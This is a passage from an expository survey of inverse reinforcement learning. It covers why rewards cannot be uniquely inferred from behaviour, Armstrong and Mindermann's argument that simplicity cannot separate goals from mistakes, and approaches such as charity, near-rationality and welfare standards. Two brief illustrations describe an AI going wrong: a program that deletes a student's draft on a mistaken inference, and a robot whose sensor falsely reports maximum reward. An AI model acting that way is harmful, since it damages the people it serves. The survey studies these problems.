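| Reward for each period on the hilltop | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for each period in the village | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of the steep path | 1 | −8 + 9 = 1 |
| Total value of the level path | 0 | 0 |

A reward of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on arrival, and 9 at the junction one period earlier. Both walkers therefore value the steep path at 1 more than the level one, and both take it 73% of the time. A potential of −10 on the hilltop and 0 elsewhere turns Nora's rewards into Omar's. It adds 0.9 · (−10) = −9 to the reward for the steep path and 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward for each period on the hilltop.

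Suppose a landslide diverts the steep path to the village. Nora still gets 1 for the climb, so she still takes it 73% of the time. Omar would get −8 for the climb and no view, so he now takes it only about once in 3,000 walks. An observer could not have predicted which of them would change, even after watching any number of their walks before the landslide.

This is consistent with the 1999 result, which holds in every environment, because Ng and his colleagues allowed the reward to depend on the state the agent reaches. If Omar's −9 were a penalty for reaching the hilltop, he would no longer receive it after the landslide and would behave just like Nora. He behaves differently because the penalty is for the climb itself. Before the landslide, everyone who climbs also reaches the hilltop, so we cannot tell from behaviour which of the two is penalised.

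### Actions of known reward

The observer needs one further fact for each state, and the usual choice in econometrics is the reward for one action in that state. Economists call this an anchor action. If its reward is zero, the formula for the reward becomes

V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s)

where E now averages over the states that the anchor action leads to. There is one such equation for each state, and because γ is less than 1, together they have exactly one solution. Once the observer knows V, the formula for r gives every other reward. Magnac and Thesmar proved this result, and Kang sets out the proof in these steps.

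If the observer assumes that the level path, the hilltop and the village all have a reward of zero, then V is zero at both the hilltop and the village, and the value of taking the level path is also zero. A walker who takes the steep path 73% of the time must value it at 1 more than the level path, so the reward for the climb itself must be 1. This is correct for Nora. For Omar, it is 9 too high, and the observer would wrongly predict that he keeps climbing after the landslide.

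Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it rules out no policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Both descriptions are accurate. Because the assumption rules out no policy, behaviour in the same environment can never show that it is wrong. The assumption therefore differs from the choice of zero and unit for a utility function, which doesn't affect any prediction.

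The observer needs a reason from outside the data to accept the anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in paid instalments. The researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so they set the reward for stopping to zero. They then inferred the other rewards and concluded from them that a publisher would earn more by charging for gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The assumption is plausible, but if readers feel relieved to stop after a dull episode, their relief would appear in the model as a dislike of reading on.

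### Observing several environments

An observer who sees what the walker does after the landslide can learn more about the walker's rewards. Let d be the reward for the steep path minus the reward for the level path, and let k be the reward for a period on the hilltop minus the reward for a period in the village. Before the landslide, the steep path's advantage is d + 9k. After it, both paths lead to the same place, so the advantage is d. If the observer measures an advantage of 1 both before and after, then d is 1 and k is 0, which describes Nora. If the observer measures 1 before and −8 after, then d is −8 and k is 1, which describes Omar.

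Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can identify the whole reward function up to a constant, provided that they differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an observer can check. Each environment has its own unknown values, V₁ and V₂, which makes 2|S| unknowns. Because the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments, the two formulas for it must agree:

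V₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂ · E₂[V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

Each combination of state and action gives one such equation. The reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent. The walkers' case requires five independent equations, but there are only four combinations: two paths at the junction and one way of staying in each place. The observer can work out d and k, but not, for example, whether the walker likes both paths or dislikes both.

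The two environments can differ only in the discount factor, if the observer can find two agents with the same rewards but different patience. At the junction, someone with Omar's tastes and a discount factor of 0.5 would value the view at only 1. The steep path would be worth −7 to him, so he would usually take the level path. Someone with Nora's tastes would climb as often as she does, no matter how impatient they were.

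This comparison requires the observer to know how patient each agent is. A man with a discount factor of 0.5 who gets a reward of 9 for each period on the hilltop and −8 for the climb would behave just like Omar before the landslide. Researchers often assume a value for the discount factor, though Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) identified it from data under certain restrictions on the rewards.

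Using several environments also requires the goal to stay the same across them. Suppose the landslide covers the steep path in mud, so that Nora's reward for climbing it falls from 1 to −8. She switches to the level path, and the observer measures an advantage of 1 before and −8 after. These figures match Omar's, so the observer concludes that Nora loves the view, when in fact she does not care about it. Rolland and colleagues also warn that their condition is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, which an observer usually has to estimate.

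If the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function, even up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its future depends only on its own present value, not on the agent's actions or anything else in the model. The weather is an example, and in many models so are stock prices and customer demand. Suppose we add 10 to Nora's reward on every rainy day, whatever she does. She can't influence the weather, so she has no reason to act differently in any environment where the weather is exogenous. Her walks therefore can't show whether she likes rain, just as the gardener's bets couldn't show that he did.

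### Restrictions on the form of the reward

An observer may also assume something about what the agent cares about, commonly that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. In the walkers' case this makes d zero, so 9k must be 1, and each period on the hilltop must be worth 1/9 more than one in the village. This observer would expect the walker to be indifferent between the paths after the landslide. Different assumptions therefore lead to very different predictions, although they all fit the same behaviour.

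| Assumption | Inferred goal | Predicted use of the steep path after the landslide |
|---|---|---|
| The level path, the hilltop and the village are each worth 0 | The climb is worth 1 | 73% |
| Only places matter, not paths | The hilltop is worth 1/9 more per period than the village | 50% |
| The steep path is worth 8 less than the level path | The hilltop is worth 1 more per period than the village | 0.03% |

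The assumption that only states matter has had some success in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, after training. An ant trained by imitation failed completely, while one that used a reward inferred with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning developed a new crawling gait. This method tries to learn the reward and the shaping potential separately. Kang shows that its guarantee requires the reward to depend only on the state, the outcome of each action to be certain, the states to be suitably connected, and the training to reach an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

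Another common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as distance and steepness. The observer then has to find only one weight per feature instead of a number for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features make the reward easier to identify. But if the list leaves out something the agent cares about, the weights on the other features have to explain the behaviour it caused. An observer who modelled Omar's walks using steepness but not the view would conclude that he likes steep paths.

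If the agent faces a deadline, the observer can also learn from how its behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. On the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so its choice reveals only the immediate rewards. If Omar had to go home as soon as he reached the top, he would not climb. Comparing his last choice with earlier ones helps only if his rewards stay the same. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, relax this assumption and look for the reward function that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period of constant rewards as far as the behaviour allows before introducing a change. They prove that no other reward function that fits the behaviour changes fewer times. But an agent whose tastes drift gradually would appear to change its goal in a few sudden jumps.

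### Predictions that every candidate shares

An observer can make some predictions without identifying the goal, because those predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Suppose someone offers both walkers a payment worth 2 for taking the level path. The steep path is still worth 1 to each of them and the level path is now worth 2, so both climb only 27% of the time. The observer can make such a prediction for any known addition to the rewards that does not change the transition probabilities. Two reward functions that differ by a shaping term still differ by the same term after the addition, so they still produce the same policy.

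Multiplying a reward, unlike adding to it, can affect Nora and Omar differently. If steps cut into the hillside halve both the pleasure and the pain of climbing, the steep path is worth 0.5 to Nora and −4 + 9 = 5 to Omar. She would then climb 62% of the time and he would climb more than 99%. An observer who could not tell them apart could therefore predict the effect of the payment but not of the steps.

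Rawat and Rust report that Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who studied econometric models, and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that some predictions about new conditions hold even when the data do not identify the rewards. Other predictions can change with the identifying assumption the researcher chooses.

Observing behaviour in several environments allows more predictions, even if it does not identify the whole reward function. An observer who knows d and k can predict how the walker will respond to any rerouting. If the steep path led to the hilltop only half the time and otherwise to the village, its advantage would be d + 4.5k, which is 1 for Nora and −3.5 for Omar. The prediction is the same whether the walker likes both paths or dislikes both. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition under which data from two environments are enough to find the best policy in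 a third.

When the reward functions that fit the behaviour disagree, the observer can choose the option whose worst possible loss across all of them is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and criticise the usual practice of picking one reward function that fits and treating it as the true one.

Suppose that after the landslide a guide has to choose a path for a walker who has either Nora's goal or Omar's. Compared with each walker's best option, the steep path would mean a loss of 8 for Omar, and the level path would mean a loss of 1 for Nora. The guide should therefore choose the level path, even though both walkers usually took the steep one before. If the guide can choose at random, taking the steep path one time in nine reduces the worst expected loss to 8/9.

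Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for a given use. If the guide only had to match how well the walkers did before the landslide, the uninformativeness would be zero, because the guide could copy their choices and do just as well for either of them. After the landslide, it depends on which goals the guide considers possible. Any d and k for which d + 9k = 1 fit the earlier behaviour, so the possible loss is unlimited unless the size of the rewards is limited. Lazzati and Metelli limit the rewards by assuming that each one lies between 0 and 1.

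## Allowing for an agent that makes mistakes

Nora and Omar plan well, so their walks reflect what they want. Real people often plan badly. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An observer who assumes good planning would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, use this example to show that assuming the wrong kind of mistake is no better than assuming good planning. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who blamed the missed deadline on impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A program that acted on this inference might delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

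### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the agent's goal into behaviour, including any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If π is the agent's policy, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every situation, so the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data.

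Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, including R. So if the planner could be anything, behaviour does not rule out any goal.

For example, Ben drinks coffee every morning, although he could have tea. Suppose he prefers one of the two, and consider four possible planners:

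| Planner | What he drinks if he prefers coffee | What he drinks if he prefers tea |
|---|---|---|
| Does what he wants | coffee | tea |
| Does the opposite of what he wants | tea | coffee |
| Always drinks coffee | coffee | coffee |
| Always drinks tea | tea | tea |

There are eight combinations of planner and preference, and Ben's choice of coffee rules out four. He prefers coffee in two of the remaining four and tea in the other two. If the observer considers all four planners equally likely, the probability that Ben chooses coffee is 1/2 whichever drink he prefers, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about his preference.

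The observer can learn something by assuming that some planners are more likely than others. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.9 to Ben doing what he wants, 0.02 to his doing the opposite, and 0.04 to each of the fixed habits. The probability that Ben chooses coffee is then 0.94 if he prefers coffee and 0.06 if he prefers tea, so seeing him choose coffee favours the first preference by about 16 to 1. But the observer cannot get these probabilities from watching Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and they compare the problem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

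### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three explanations that fit any policy at all. They call these degenerate, because each one simply restates the agent's behaviour. In Ben's case they are:

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Planner | What to serve him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ignores his goals | 0 | 0 | Always drinks coffee | It makes no difference |
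| He wants exactly what he does | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Coffee |
| He does the opposite of what he wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Tea |

The same method works for an agent that faces thousands of situations. For instance, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, like the dated utility function that could explain any of Clara's purchases.

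Most people would think of a fourth explanation, that Ben would like to give up coffee but finds it hard to wake up without it. This also fits what he does and may well be true, but nothing he does favours it over the other three.

### The cost of a wrong guess

An observer who only wants to predict Ben's next drink can use any of these explanations, but someone who wants to make him a drink he likes may fail by choosing the wrong one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how well a machine can do in the worst case when it receives a faulty signal of its true reward. For example, a household robot's sensor might short-circuit in the shower and register the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this limit to helping people by treating human behaviour as a faulty signal of what a perfect planner with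 the same goal would do.

Suppose a helper makes Ben either coffee or tea on each of ten mornings, and a drink is worth 1 to him if it is the one he prefers and 0 otherwise. If the helper serves coffee on c mornings, then compared with always getting his favourite, Ben loses 10 − c if he prefers coffee and c if he prefers tea. These two losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is half of the largest possible loss. Alternating between the drinks makes both losses exactly 5.

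The general proof works the same way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let R⁻ = 1 − R be the reversed reward function. Over t steps, any policy's total under R and its total under R⁻ add up to t. Let M be the highest total that any policy can reach under R, and m the lowest. The highest total under R⁻ is then t − m. So the policy's loss under R plus its loss under R⁻ is

M + (t − m) − t = M − m

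So at least one of the two losses is half of M − m or more, and M − m is the most that any policy could lose under R. Choosing the R that makes M − m largest proves the theorem.

This limit applies only if the helper cannot rule out the reversed goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds a similar limit, half of the attainable value, for smaller sets of goals that are varied enough. The limit also concerns the worst case, not the average. If the helper began with even odds and is now 94% confident that Ben prefers coffee, serving it every morning has an expected loss of only 0.6. So the theorem is a reason to alternate between coffee and tea only if the helper has no idea how Ben's behaviour relates to his wants.

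### Why more environments do not help

The landslide showed an observer whether a walker had Nora's goal or Omar's. But that inference relied on knowing how the walker plans. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A woman who hates climbing but always does what she likes least would therefore behave exactly like Nora before the landslide, after it and in any other environment.

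Shah and colleagues consider requiring the agent to plan in the same way across similar tasks, rather than allowing a different planner for each environment. This is a substantial assumption, since people may have different biases in cooking and in driving. The requirement would still not exclude the reversed pair, because that pair uses one planner throughout.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

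Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. The main claim of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* is that simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour, even though the hypothesis that a man always does the opposite of what he wants sounds unnecessarily complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program can compute a policy by applying any planner that fits it to the matching reward function, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. Each degenerate explanation needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. For example, the planner that always drinks coffee ignores its input, and taking the action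 with the highest reward requires only a short loop. The degenerate explanations are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation that fits the policy.

Goals are useful because they make behaviour simpler to describe. A short chess program can contain the rules, the aim of winning and a search for good moves, and it produces a move for an astronomical number of positions. But the program is also a short description of those moves. A degenerate explanation can include the whole program, run it to find each move, and give that move a reward of 1.

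How much of this argument Armstrong and Mindermann prove depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of human behaviour and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The lengths of the shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes. They therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if converting any pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c to its complexity. They prove that in such a language:

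- each of the three degenerate explanations is within c of the simplest explanation that fits the policy;
- reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the complexity by at most c.

Both results follow almost directly from the definition of a c-reasonable language. The substantive claim is that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c. Armstrong and Mindermann support this by noting that the necessary programs are short, but they do not calculate a value for c. A NIPS 2018 referee, commenting on an earlier draft with somewhat different theorems, complained that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound.

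The size of the difference in complexity matters because a simplicity prior commonly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. The second result therefore still allows a simplicity prior to strongly favour a goal over its reverse, or the reverse over the goal. In practice the difference is probably tiny, since a programmer can turn a search for the highest value into a search for the lowest by changing one symbol.

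The last step in the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible explanation has to include how much each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of these choices would have to include how much stronger the effect was, and for whom. An explanation that treats everything people do as what they want can leave out these details.

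They also argue that the policy does not already contain this information, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to goals, despite centuries of thought about rationality. This is weak evidence, because other simple procedures also went undiscovered for centuries. But the argument about biases is convincing, and the same referee accepted the paper's defence of the assumption and raised its score.

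Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length penalises a planner that recomputes the agent's policy for every action it compares, but the explanation that Ben ignores his goals escapes this penalty because it runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each degenerate explanation keeps one of the two extremely simple. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but an observer could then divide the complexity in any proportion by saying that the agent ignores its goals in some situations and wants exactly what it does in others.

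*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. It might not for the helper with the coffee pot, because the simplest explanations include one under which the helper should serve coffee and another under which it should serve tea.

### Perverse rivals to ordinary theories

Physical theories, including Newton's, also have rivals that no observation can rule out. For example, invisible angels might push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists carry on without refuting this theory, so someone might conclude that the problem with goals is only ordinary scepticism.

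Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the choice between relativity and angels has no practical consequences, because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. Explanations of a person's behaviour can also agree on every prediction, but they imply opposite ways of helping that person. A program designed to satisfy Ben's preferences would bring him coffee under one explanation and keep it away from him under another.

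A reply to Armstrong's post gives a more worrying example. An observer might reasonably infer that someone drinks coffee out of weakness and would rather not. But similar reasoning could lead them to conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since people who try it go on to behave as if they wanted it. The two inferences differ only in which behaviour the observer counts as the mistake.

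The contrast with physics is not absolute. In an example from another reply, someone who cared about the welfare of angels would have a reason to care which theory is true. But such concerns are rare in physics, whereas anyone who tries to help Ben needs to know what he wants. So we cannot safely ignore underdetermination here, even if physicists usually can.

### Charity

People seem able to tell each other's goals from their mistakes, since they judge both every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Philosophers had already tried to say what such assumptions might be. Davidson held that an interpreter has to see other people as largely consistent and as right about most things by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis's principle of charity applies to desires as well as beliefs. In its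 1974 version, we should also represent a person as desiring what he ought to, given his history, and as having good reasons for what he does.

Lewis's requirement of good reasons rules out the explanations that Ben always does the opposite of what he wants and that he ignores his goals. It does not rule out the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does, since that would make him perfectly rational. To avoid concluding that the student wants sleepless nights, the interpreter also has to assume that people usually want sensible things. That assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the interpreter's own view of what is sensible will influence the answer.

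A follower of Davidson could make a stronger reply, because Davidson thought that we must interpret people charitably to treat them as having beliefs and desires at all. On this view, we can't explain Ben's behaviour by supposing that he wants tea but always thwarts his own wishes, because nothing about Ben could make it true that he wants tea if he never shows any sign of wanting it. This is a good reply to the most extreme explanations, but it is less helpful with the student or a reluctant coffee drinker, where both explanations describe a recognisable human being.

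Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which facts other than behaviour seem to show which explanation of an action is right. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the two cards. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would still need to know what the variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a human brain.

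*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a more precise form of charity called resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. It allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices people make after long thought. If Ben grabs coffee half asleep but picks tea whenever he stops to think, the observer would conclude that he probably prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can apply this approach in practice. They add that anyone who explains biases as good use of effort in the environments where people evolved is assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

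### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

Shah and colleagues tested how well an agent's goals can be inferred using a modest assumption about how it plans. They simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious, or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and every type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. They scored each inferred goal by how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing it.

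| What the observer assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent takes better actions more often, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the planner, but the goal is known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent plans nearly perfectly, and its behaviour shows how it deviates | 86.4% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way in every task | 2.6% |

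The figure of 2.6% shows how much the assumption of near-rationality contributes, because the method that produced it differed from the one above it only in not starting from a network trained to plan well. Yet when Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls of the grids, this method predicted behaviour better, getting 72% of a perfect planner's moves right, compared with 64% for the method that assumed near-rationality. An observer who chose between the two methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

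Learning the planner also introduces error, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the agent planned perfectly, the researchers recovered 98% of the reward with an exact planning model and about 87% with a learned one. The exact model also did better for biased agents that made no random errors, although its assumptions about them were wrong. But for an otherwise unbiased agent that made random errors, it recovered less than 9%. A wrong assumption can therefore be nearly harmless or ruinous, and the observer may get no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of how the agent decides still yields a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the agent's own.

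The researchers could score these results because they had chosen the simulated agents' goals. With real people, somebody first has to decide what the goal was in the tasks where it is supposedly known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn directly which goals go with which behaviour, without modelling how the agent plans. This avoids some mistaken assumptions about planning, but the method would also learn any mistakes in the goals assigned to those tasks.

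If the observer knows what bias an agent has, the bias can help the observer infer the agent's goal. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a dangerous hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer cannot tell which one it prefers. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the larger reward.

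### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Recent work tries to replace a full model of the planner with a weaker assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a limit on how much each person loses through mistakes. If drinks are worth between 0 and 1 to Ben, and he loses at most 0.2 a morning through mistakes, then when he chooses coffee, tea can be worth at most 0.2 more to him. With a limit of 1, the observer could not rule out any goal, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

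When several people share a goal, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy everyone's limit. The observer can therefore infer the goal even if each person is fairly incompetent, as long as their skills differ. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use just one. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the amount by which the best policy under the inferred rewards fell short of optimal dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that assumes random errors barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high reward to whatever people do most often, and most of them took the long way round.

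Kim and colleagues obtained a smaller improvement with a language model that had to learn to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each understood only one. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the limits do not exclude the true goal. If nobody knows the correct limits, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance, but this requires an independent standard of good performance. Even with correct limits, a constant reward function remains possible because it fits any behaviour. To avoid it, they choose the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the observer assumes is worse.

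*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Suppose a woman tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero can infer her favourite from her choices. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no method can reliably infer how much she likes each option, so the observer cannot reliably tell whether comedies are a close second or she detests them.

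The observer can learn more by assuming that the person's choices of film always vary as the standard model of random errors predicts, and that her estimates of what she likes become accurate. The observer can then eventually work out how much more she likes one kind of film than another from how often she chooses each. Neither assumption fits a student who underestimates every paper and never learns.

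*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for experts who make mistakes, provided they behave like a good planner with a slightly different goal. For example, an expert who makes more random errors than the observer expects behaves like one who cares a little less about everything. The inferred goal is then about as good a guide in new environments as the expert's own behaviour. It is reasonable to assume that an expert's goal is close to what its behaviour suggests, but this assumption can't answer someone who suspects that the agent's goal is far from it, because it presupposes that they are wrong.

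### Judging welfare without inferring a goal

A government that wants to know whether a policy makes people better off may not need to model their planner. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposed a standard of welfare for people whose choices are inconsistent. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. The government may then treat x as better for her than y, without saying what she wants or why she chooses as she does.

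Suppose someone chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day she takes the $100 rather than wait another day. She has chosen each option over the other, so the standard does not rank them. It still ranks $100 above $90 on the same day, provided she never chooses the $90 over the $100.

The ranking cannot be circular, provided that the person would choose something if all the options in the circle were available together. The shopper in the earlier example chose an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple. If all three were available and she chose the apple, she would have chosen an apple when she could have had a plum. She would therefore not unambiguously choose plums over apples, so the ranking would not be circular. The same argument works whichever fruit she chooses.

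*Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends this approach because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other standard ranks more options without ever overruling a choice. But if Ben drinks coffee every morning, the standard ranks coffee as better for him than tea, even if he has been trying to give up coffee for years. It can detect a mistake only if he sometimes chooses differently, and even then it just leaves the two drinks unranked. It also relies on the normative assumption that people's choices deserve deference. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the standard leaves some options unranked and allow for refinements. For instance, an observer could disregard choices that Ben made while misinformed or half asleep, but would first have to find out which choices those were.

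## Choosing further evidence and stating what it supports

To find out which coffees Ben chose while half asleep, an observer could ask him, time his decisions or even examine his brain. How much of this is worth doing depends on how the observer will use the answer.

### What the inference is for

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions does not need to know its goal, as Nora's and Omar's identical walks showed. Zhao and Liang (2023) inferred the goals of taxi drivers in Shanghai. According to Rawat and Rust, Zhao and Liang succeeded partly because they only tried to match routes like those they had observed.

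To predict behaviour in new conditions, such as the walks after the landslide, the observer needs to know at least the parts of the goal that the change affects. Learning those parts takes an added assumption or a second environment. Experiments can check such predictions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) estimated a model of family decisions from Mexican families who could not get a new school subsidy. Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how families who could get it would respond.

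To serve the agent's interests, the observer also needs a normative assumption about which acts are mistakes. As with Ben's coffee, no experiment like Todd and Wolpin's can check that assumption.

### Routes in Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust, the study of 110 million Google Maps trips improved route quality by 16–24%. The study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), measures quality only by how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. Its baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose by 15.9%, from about 43% to about 50%. The 24.1% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a small set of test cities.

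The researchers trained and tested the model on trips from different days within the same two weeks. The study therefore supports using the model to predict behaviour in familiar conditions. It also gives a little support for predictions in new conditions, because the inferred rewards are for individual stretches of road and a planner can add them up along a route to any destination. But accuracy fell when the researchers applied rewards learned in one region to another. They interpret this as a difference in local preferences, though it could also reflect local conditions that the model leaves out.

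An example from Nottingham shows how a reward can fit behaviour without describing what anyone wants. The map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. The model compensated by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. It then recommended the right route, but drivers presumably don't value the gated stretch itself. If someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the model would overrate the road.

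The study does not show that the new routes serve travellers' interests. A route can match the one someone drove even if they would have been happier with another, and Barnes and colleagues accept that some of the inferred rewards do not reflect users' true preferences. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, some of whom were probably following its suggestions.

### What agents say they want

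If Omar tells the observer that he hates the climb but loves the view, the observer can predict what he will do after a landslide without waiting for one. Statements can also help distinguish goals from mistakes, which the observer cannot do just by watching someone in more environments. For instance, Ben might say that he has been trying to give up coffee.

But speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too. If his doctor is in the room, Ben might say he wants to give up coffee even if he doesn't. To treat his statement as evidence of his goal, the observer has to assume that he knows what he wants, understands the question and has no reason to mislead.

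Even so, there are good reasons to ask people directly. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, describes a hypothetical smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are available. The pantry's software infers that he prefers them, but he may want to eat more healthily and give in because they are there. The chapter also describes how doctors' prescriptions change over the day as they tire. A program that treated all their decisions alike would learn the effects of tiredness as if they were medical judgements. Asking people does not avoid this problem entirely, because professional raters get tired too, and their answers can depend on their mood or on the examples they have just seen.

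### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

The same problem arises for recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a website. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts largely by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by clicking, liking or replying. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared these rankings with what users said they wanted.

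In February 2023, researchers collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users. For each user, they took about ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see it.

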